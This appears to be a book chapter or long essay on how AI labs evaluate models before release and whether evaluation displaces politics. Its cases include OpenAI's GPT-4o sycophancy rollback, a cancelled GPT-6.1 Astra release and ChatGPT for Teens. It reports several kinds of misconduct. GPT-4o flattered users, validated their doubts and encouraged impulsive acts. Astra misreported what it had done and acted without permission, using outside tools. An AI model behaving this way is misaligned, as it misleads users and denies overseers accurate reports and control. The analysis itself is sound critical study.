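OpenAI has published a much fuller account of a single decision. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and within days it began withdrawing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem from the following week, explains that the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

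During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

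OpenAI then reviewed the updated model in several ways. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. The small number of ordinary users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who did "vibe checks", the company's informal name for long conversations with a model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it.

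OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update, citing positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

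The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks, and OpenAI drew much the same lesson. But the A/B test also consisted of human judgements, made by real users, and would count towards DeepMind's human interaction layer. Its weakness was that a thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked an answer when they read it, while advice that flatters a person into quitting a job may do its damage weeks later. In its first statement, which a user quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

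Thumbs-up data had also helped to train the update, and it was among the measures OpenAI uses to judge an A/B test. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. DeepMind's researchers had recommended separating development tests from assurance tests for this reason, although they were thinking mainly of lists of prompts.

OpenAI already had better evidence. In March, it and the MIT Media Lab had published studies of loneliness and emotional dependence among ChatGPT users. A month later, OpenAI released an update without using this research, which it had paid for. According to the post-mortem, work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process for releasing models. The people who decided on releases had no procedure for taking the research into account, which is what Ali and her colleagues meant by decoupling. There is no sign that anyone suppressed the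 research.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. It acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and said this would become a larger part of its safety work.

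This goes further towards convergence than most of what laboratories publish. The post-mortem treats OpenAI's own training choices and its decision to release the model as causes of the harm, and the company withdrew a product and announced new rules. But the post-mortem is still a company's account of itself. It does not name the people who made the decision, or discuss whether they faced a deadline or how much subscription revenue a more agreeable chatbot might have brought in. Leveson would have asked why the release seemed sensible to those people. The testers whose impressions OpenAI now promises to respect are also its own model designers, so the new rules add a different kind of evidence but give no one outside the company a say in release decisions.

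### The model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a much bigger release. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

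OpenAI wanted this model and was within weeks of launching it, so the decision clearly passes the fourth test. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The sacrifice was smaller than it may seem, though, because OpenAI planned to concentrate on improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

OpenAI had promised after the sycophancy case to block launches over deception, and deception was one of the reasons for this decision. However, the promise that would have made a difference in April 2025 was to listen to uneasy testers when the metrics looked good. In September 2026 the metrics looked bad and researchers also raised concerns, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do if testers were again uneasy about a model with good metrics. Other pressures may have contributed too. According to Zeff, the decision followed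 a summer of reports about AI systems across the industry going rogue, and OpenAI might well have feared becoming the next example. The motive matters for predicting whether OpenAI would do the same in a year with fewer such reports.

The tests that led to the costly decision to stop GPT-6.1 Astra measured the model's behaviour. Whether a model asks permission concerns its relationship with the user, but a tester can score it without studying any users. DeepMind's researchers would probably put most such tests in the capability layer, which developers already tested most.

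### Searching for a similar decision about people or society

There is no comparable public case of a laboratory cancelling or delaying a release because of what a study found about users, jobs or institutions. The manipulation test of Gemini 3 Pro could have led to a cancellation or delay but did not. The rollback of GPT-4o came closest, but it happened after release, when the model had in effect been tested on its whole user base.

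The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17 is a more doubtful example of research changing a product. Elgan (2026) writes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that this version has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, and must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Research on emotional dependence would recommend a rule like the last one. But Elgan does not report that any study prompted it, and a company could adopt the same rule to satisfy parents or lawyers.

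The launch shows that OpenAI can tell a chatbot not to claim affection for its users. If adults lack that protection, the company has decided to leave it out, and evaluators could ask it to justify the decision. Elgan goes further and calls the launch an admission that OpenAI knows its chatbot is harmful, knows how to make it less so, and profits from the harm. This overstates what the company knows, because a feature may endanger a 14-year-old and do little harm to most adults.

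An announced change is also weaker evidence than one shown to work. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media published its own tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported that protections OpenAI said it had included did not work as promised. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the group found failures in five key areas and rated the product an unacceptable risk. Outsiders could establish this because the product was already on sale, but they were not in a position to stop its release.

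### Whether evaluation displaces politics

Some critics would not be reassured even if evaluations had led companies to cancel many releases. They argue that evaluation makes AI companies look accountable without changing who owns the technology, how labour is treated or how much power the companies hold. Three works make this argument, and each proposes a different mechanism.

Brian Chen, who later co-wrote Data & Society's brief on the word "sociotechnical", warned about the word "safety" in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). He was responding to a two-week period in which President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the British and American governments announced new safety bodies. Politicians liked the word because it could cover both extinction and discrimination. Chen feared that people who joined a coalition around it would be offered only audits, evaluations and reporting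 requirements as remedies. They could ask whether a system that collects data and weakens workers had passed its tests, but not whether anyone should run a business that way.

The support for this comes from the history of American policing. The political scientist Naomi Murakawa has argued that the Truman administration tried to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising freedom from "lawless violence", which implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up improving police procedure, and the prisons grew. This illustrates how a well-meant policy can have unwanted effects, but an analogy can only suggest what to look for in AI policy. Chen acknowledges that Biden's order also dealt with harms in housing, work and education. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the federal bureaucracy that Chen warned about had little time to grow, and its decline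 did not bring the structural reforms any closer.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a more specific mechanism, drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu (2003) distinguished two ways to reduce the burden of a law. People can avoid it, as the designers of file-sharing networks tried to avoid copyright, or they can change it, chiefly by lobbying. Yew and Judge think evaluations can help with the second. Companies promise to adopt specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a given level of capability. The argument is then that the public can rely on these voluntary promises because the tests are scientific, but that lawmakers should wait and fund more research because the science is young. That research makes the tests look more scientific, which strengthens the case for relying on the promises.

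Companies have made the second of these arguments. In 2024, when California was considering the safety bill SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the immaturity of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should concentrate on developing "nascent" evaluation methods. Yew and Judge also point out that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for a fund that supports independent research on evaluation. They compare this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

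These statements show that companies used the state of evaluation as an argument against strict rules, but not that the argument persuaded anybody. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his veto message objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting. People in science studies might have made the same argument about context, so politicians can evidently use sociotechnical reasoning to reject a law as well as to improve one. The companies' argument was convenient for them, but it also had some support, since DeepMind's own survey had found large gaps in the available tests.

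Yew and Judge note that one may have to know the motives behind an argument to call it a pretext. They prefer to examine how companies frame a technology and what else it does for them, and they do not claim that evaluations are necessarily ineffective. Sometimes they do discuss motives, as when they warn that safety measures "may be strategically co-opted to serve business interests". Their best evidence concerns effects. They report that Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, often kept both its results and companies' responses to them confidential, citing security and intellectual property. If so, a government's tests might reassure the public even when nobody outside can tell whether the company acted on them. Anthropic's remark in 2023 that its new safety policy would not alter current uses of Claude is weaker evidence, because the policy's strictest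 conditions were for more capable models that did not yet exist.

Vertesi, boyd (who also co-wrote *Owning Ethics*) and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026). They argue that a small network of companies and investors is gaining control of chips, data centres, energy and capital while everybody else debates what they call decoys: what AI really is, whether it is inevitable, what it will disrupt, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. In their account, a decoy misdirects people whether or not anyone intended it to. Well-meaning critics create some decoys themselves, and help the industry by treating its products as what matters.

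Vertesi and colleagues define the safety decoy as treating safety as a matter of "contextual use and technical details" while setting aside the growth of this network of power. On that definition, DeepMind's outer layers have the same problem, although most critics of laboratories would expect a sociotechnical approach to be part of the solution. An evaluator could study every user and every hospital and still ignore the investors. Vertesi and colleagues think that inviting affected communities to take part does not help either, because the communities may reduce a system's bias while others still decide where capital goes and which resources to extract.

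They are right that none of the laboratory decisions described above transferred ownership or gave outsiders control. They offer much less evidence that attention to safety caused the concentration of power, or even that it prevented resistance. One of their examples is the change in funding in 2023, when academics and civil society groups had to present their work as being about AI, for or against, to win grants. This shows that AI attracted money and attention, but not that antitrust cases or labour campaigns lost them to safety evaluation in particular. Researchers could test that by following legislators or campaign groups over several years to see whether they dropped demands about ownership and working conditions once companies offered tests, but none of the three works does this.

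The argument is also hard to refute because it counts so many responses to AI as decoys. If OpenAI releases a dangerous model, the network gains a product, and if OpenAI shelves the model, the company gains a reputation for caution, which Vertesi and colleagues would expect it to sell. Both may be true, but people who use ChatGPT to run their business are better off without a model that misreports what it has done. The argument may help evaluators notice what they tend to overlook, but it is a poor guide to what they should do next because it doesn't distinguish between releasing such a model and shelving it.

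### The case for working from inside

People who work with the laboratories can reply that insiders win changes that outsiders cannot. Chen accepts that people in ethics teams, universities and government are making AI safer. There is evidence of such changes, though most are small. For example, according to Weidinger and colleagues, Google DeepMind's research ethics committee reviewed the protections for participants in its safety evaluations, which included limits on hours, the right to opt out and a living wage. These protections changed the treatment of labour, which critics say evaluation leaves untouched, but they applied only to participants in these tests, not to everyone who labels data for Google. By contrast, the insiders who felt that something was wrong with GPT-4o had access but no authority, and they did not prevent its release.

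Refusing to take part also has drawbacks. If social scientists had stayed away from OpenAI, it would probably still have run A/B tests, and there might have been no research on emotional dependence to bring into the release process afterwards. Some facts, such as what a company pays its annotators, are almost impossible to establish without its cooperation. But nobody can observe what a company would have done if it hadn't employed its critics, so this argument for taking part is as hard to test as the theory of decoys. It also doesn't account for the legitimacy that respected researchers lend to decisions they fail to change, which is how Selznick's formal co-optation works.

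*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) argues from two case studies that sociotechnical findings become part of AI governance through meaningful relationships. Researchers are often told to "translate" their findings for policymakers, as if academic prose were the only obstacle, and the paper argues that this advice overlooks how complicated policymaking is. Two cases can show how findings enter governance but not how often, and three of the four researchers work at Data & Society, which exists partly to build such relationships. Still, the argument fits the other evidence. The people who released GPT-4o had access to OpenAI's work on emotional reliance, and making that work a regular part of their process would have helped more than wording it more clearly.

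Relationships are hard to maintain inside a company. Ali and her colleagues found that reorganisations kept breaking them, and even Microsoft's Social Media Collective eventually ended. Relationships can also make a researcher reluctant to offend. Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that governments should bring people from the humanities and social sciences into their own work on AI, because technical assessments cannot show how institutions and power affect a system's performance and harms. These experts would still need the companies' data, but a laboratory could not reorganise their team, and they would work for a body that can pass rules the laboratory has to follow.
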